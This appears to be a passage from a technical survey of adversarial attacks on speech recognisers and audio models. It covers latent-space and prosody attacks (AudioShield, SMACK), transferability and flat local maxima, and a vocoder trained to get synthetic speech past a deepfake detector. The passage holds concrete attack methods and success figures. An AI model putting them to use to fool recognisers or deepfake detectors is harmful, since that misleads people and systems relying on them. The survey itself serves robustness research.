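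AudioShield finds its perturbation with a PGD-style search on DeepSpeech 2, an older recogniser, with every latent entry limited to ±0.5. Jin and colleagues counted a recording as protected if the recogniser's character error rate was at least 50%. On the largest Whisper model, which was not used in the search, AudioShield protected 85% of recordings. Three earlier methods that add one fixed perturbation to the waveform protected 24% to 66%.

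The 49 listeners rated AudioShield's speech at 2.91 out of 5 and the three rival methods at 1.16 to 1.56. That is a large improvement, but AudioShield's speech still scored far below the original recordings on an automatic quality measure, at 2.45 compared with 3.99. Raising the latent limit from 0.3 to 0.6 protected more recordings but lowered the quality score, the same trade-off as with ε. In a live test, running the encoder and decoder added about 0.4 seconds of delay, compared with about 6 milliseconds for adding a ready-made waveform perturbation.

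### Changing prosody

Yu and colleagues' SMACK attack searches over prosody (the rhythm, pitch and stress of speech). It uses a speech generator that takes the original text, the original recording and a list of numbers describing the prosody. The attack changes only these numbers and keeps the text and the speaker's general tone of voice fixed.

SMACK doesn't use the attacked model's gradients. It starts with an evolutionary search that can also lengthen or shorten the list. When that search has come close enough, it estimates a gradient by trying K small random changes u₁ to u_K:

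estimated gradient = (1 / σK) · (L(p + σu₁)u₁ + … + L(p + σu_K)u_K)

Here p is the current list and σ sets the size of the changes. Changes that raise the loss get more weight, so their weighted average points roughly toward higher loss. The loss combines closeness to the target transcript with an automatic score of naturalness.

On DeepSpeech 2, SMACK produced the exact target transcript in 88.3% of attempts, with about 1,275 queries per success. Targets that sounded like the original phrase were easier to produce. This fits how the attack works, since changing the stress can turn a word into a similar one more easily than into an unrelated one.

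In a test with 168 listeners, SMACK's examples against speech recognisers received an average rating of 3.58, close to the 3.77 for the original recordings and well above the 1.89 for examples made with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack. Listeners transcribed SMACK's speech with a word error rate of 4.68%, compared with 2.15% for the originals and 18.8% for the older attack. The test used only four clips of each kind and didn't include attacks with masking thresholds, so it can't show that changing prosody sounds better than hiding a perturbation.

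### Why a sharp peak may fool only one model

AudioShield and the feature-vocoder attack both search on a surrogate model and rely on the results transferring to other models. This changes what counts as a good local optimum.

Suppose a model makes a mistake when its loss exceeds 2. On the surrogate, the loss has a sharp peak of 3 at δ = 0.008 and falls by 2 for every 0.001 of distance from it. The loss also has a flatter peak of 2.5 at δ = 0.003, where it falls by only 0.2 for every 0.001. A second model has the same two peaks, but training has shifted both by 0.001. Its loss is 1 at δ = 0.008, so it gives the correct answer there, but it makes a mistake at δ = 0.003, where its loss is 2.3.

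PGD with restarts would keep δ = 0.008, because the surrogate's loss is higher there. A better search within the ball can therefore produce an example that transfers worse.

Work on images supports this view. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a penalty from the loss that grows with the length of the gradient near the current point. Gradients are longer on the sides of a sharp peak than around a flat one, so the penalty favors flat peaks. To approximate it, the attack samples 20 nearby points at each step and averages the gradients at those points and at a second point slightly downhill from each.

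Although iterated FGSM with momentum and the flat-maximum attack both fooled the surrogate, the classifier used to craft the attacks, on all 1,000 images, they transferred to other classifiers at different rates. On a related classifier, iterated FGSM with momentum succeeded on only 51.0% of images, compared with 90.6% for the flat-maximum attack.

In that comparison, the new attack computes 40 gradients per step and the old one computes one. In a narrower test, adding a gradient penalty to the momentum attack raised average transfer by 7.2 percentage points. Averaging over nearby points, which also favours broad peaks, probably accounts for much of the rest of the gain. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory linking flatness to transfer.

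Later image studies add conditions for flatness to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that a flat region with a low loss is of little use, so the search has to keep the peak high as well as broad. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds that flatness helps once the attack has controlled the difference between the surrogates and the target. In the example, a shift of 0.004 would make the attack fail even at the flat peak.

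### Transfer between audio models

Plain iterated FGSM transfers poorly in audio. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran it on wav2vec 2.0 for 30 steps at ε = 0.03, raising the model's word error rate to 143.8%. The same audio raised the error rates of two other recognisers only from 2.0% and 2.9% on clean speech to 12.4% and 15.8%.

Their remedy is based on an experiment in which they cut each phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound, into three pieces and shuffled the pieces within it. Listeners could no longer understand the speech, but the speech model wav2vec 2.0 still transcribed it with a word error rate of 20%. Speech models evidently use very short sound patterns, and different models may use the same ones. The attack therefore adds gradients from three shuffled copies to the ordinary gradient at each step.

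Shuffling raised the error rates on the other two recognisers to 24.5% and 26.3%. The gains are real but small beside the 169.7% on the surrogate, and the perturbation was loud (ε = 0.03). One existing attack reached 30.2% on the second recogniser. Deng and colleagues didn't measure flatness, so their results don't test whether flat maxima explain transfer in audio.

The feature-vocoder attack transferred further. When computed on the small Whisper model, it raised word error rates to 53% on the large one and to about 40% on recognisers based on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Its perturbations may follow speech features that many models share, as Liao and colleagues argue, but they didn't compare the shape of the loss around the two kinds of adversarial example. Tight limits on audibility make transfer even harder. The masked perturbations computed against one speech denoiser had almost no effect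 on others.

### Do these methods overcome the limits of PGD?

Attacks that search a speech decoder's latent space remove one limit, the restriction to small waveform changes. Their success rates are hard to compare with those of waveform attacks because neither search region contains the other. A waveform ball with ε = 0.002 contains faint noise that the decoder may be unable to produce, and a latent ball contains changes of pitch or timing that the waveform ball excludes. We therefore can't infer from a failed attack in one region whether an attack in the other would succeed.

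An attacker may use both waveform and latent attacks. Suppose that a model classifies 100 recordings correctly, a waveform attack succeeds on 40 of them, a latent attack succeeds on 50, and 30 recordings are vulnerable to both. Robust accuracy is 60% under the waveform attack, 50% under the latent attack, and 40% when either may succeed.

Liao and colleagues say that matching the norms of such different perturbations would be meaningless. Instead, they discarded settings whose automatic quality scores fell below 2.5 and kept the one that caused the most errors on the surrogate. This rule is reasonable, but it lets one attack's examples sound much better than another's. On one quality measure, PGD's examples scored 3.09, compared with 3.53 for the feature attack's examples and 3.71 for clean speech.

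The bound ε does not apply to attacks that generate new audio instead of perturbing a recording, because there is no original from which to measure a distance. For example, *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a vocoder trained on the loss of a deepfake detector so that its synthetic speech passes as genuine.

The search problem remains in the new spaces. Almost all these methods follow gradients, and the decoder adds more curvature between the perturbation and the loss. There are several signs of stalling:

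- The loss that Huang and Toda used has no slope at the original recording, so they had to add a small offset to get the search moving.
- Jin and colleagues found that training towards several versions of the target phrase often led to poor local optima, so they used only one.
- In two of SMACK's attacks on speaker recognisers, the search ran out of steps without reaching the chosen speaker. Both succeeded when Yu and colleagues increased the step size.

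The last case is the same fault that makes PGD stall in a waveform ball, and the same correction fixed it.

Naturalness is also harder to establish than a limit on δ. A decoder can turn an extreme input into gibberish or a different word, and automatic scores can miss this, as the score-preserving attacks on UTMOS show. Only listeners can judge naturalness reliably, and they need to be asked whether the speech seems altered, not just how good it sounds. A rating of 3.58 shows that SMACK's speech sounds almost as good as the originals, but people might still notice that someone had changed the delivery.

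### The case for the ball

The waveform ball is a poor model of hearing, but one advantage it has over the other regions is that a tester can check the limit from the two sound files alone. A latent limit depends on a particular encoder and decoder, including the version of their parameters. Re-encoding the finished audio generally doesn't recover the perturbed latent values, so a tester also needs those values to check the limit.

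For most tasks, the correct answer also stays the same within a very small ball. Changing every sample by at most 0.0001 doesn't turn one sentence into another. A latent search might, and the model would then be right to change its transcript. Speech quality is an exception. In the UTMOS experiment, noise of 0.01 more than halved the listeners' rating, so a lower score for that audio was correct.

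A verifier can also try to prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples. To do the same for a latent region, it would have to propagate bounds through the decoder and then through the model under test, and verifiers already run out of time on modest image classifiers.

Jin and colleagues do prove something about the latent region, but it concerns the sound and not the recogniser's answer. If two latent points are within the limit τ and the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor a, the probability that no sample changes by more than r is at least

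1 − min(1, a²τ/r²)

With τ = 0.5 and a = 1, this guarantee applies only when r exceeds 0.71, which is most of the way from silence to full scale and about 350 times a waveform budget of 0.002.
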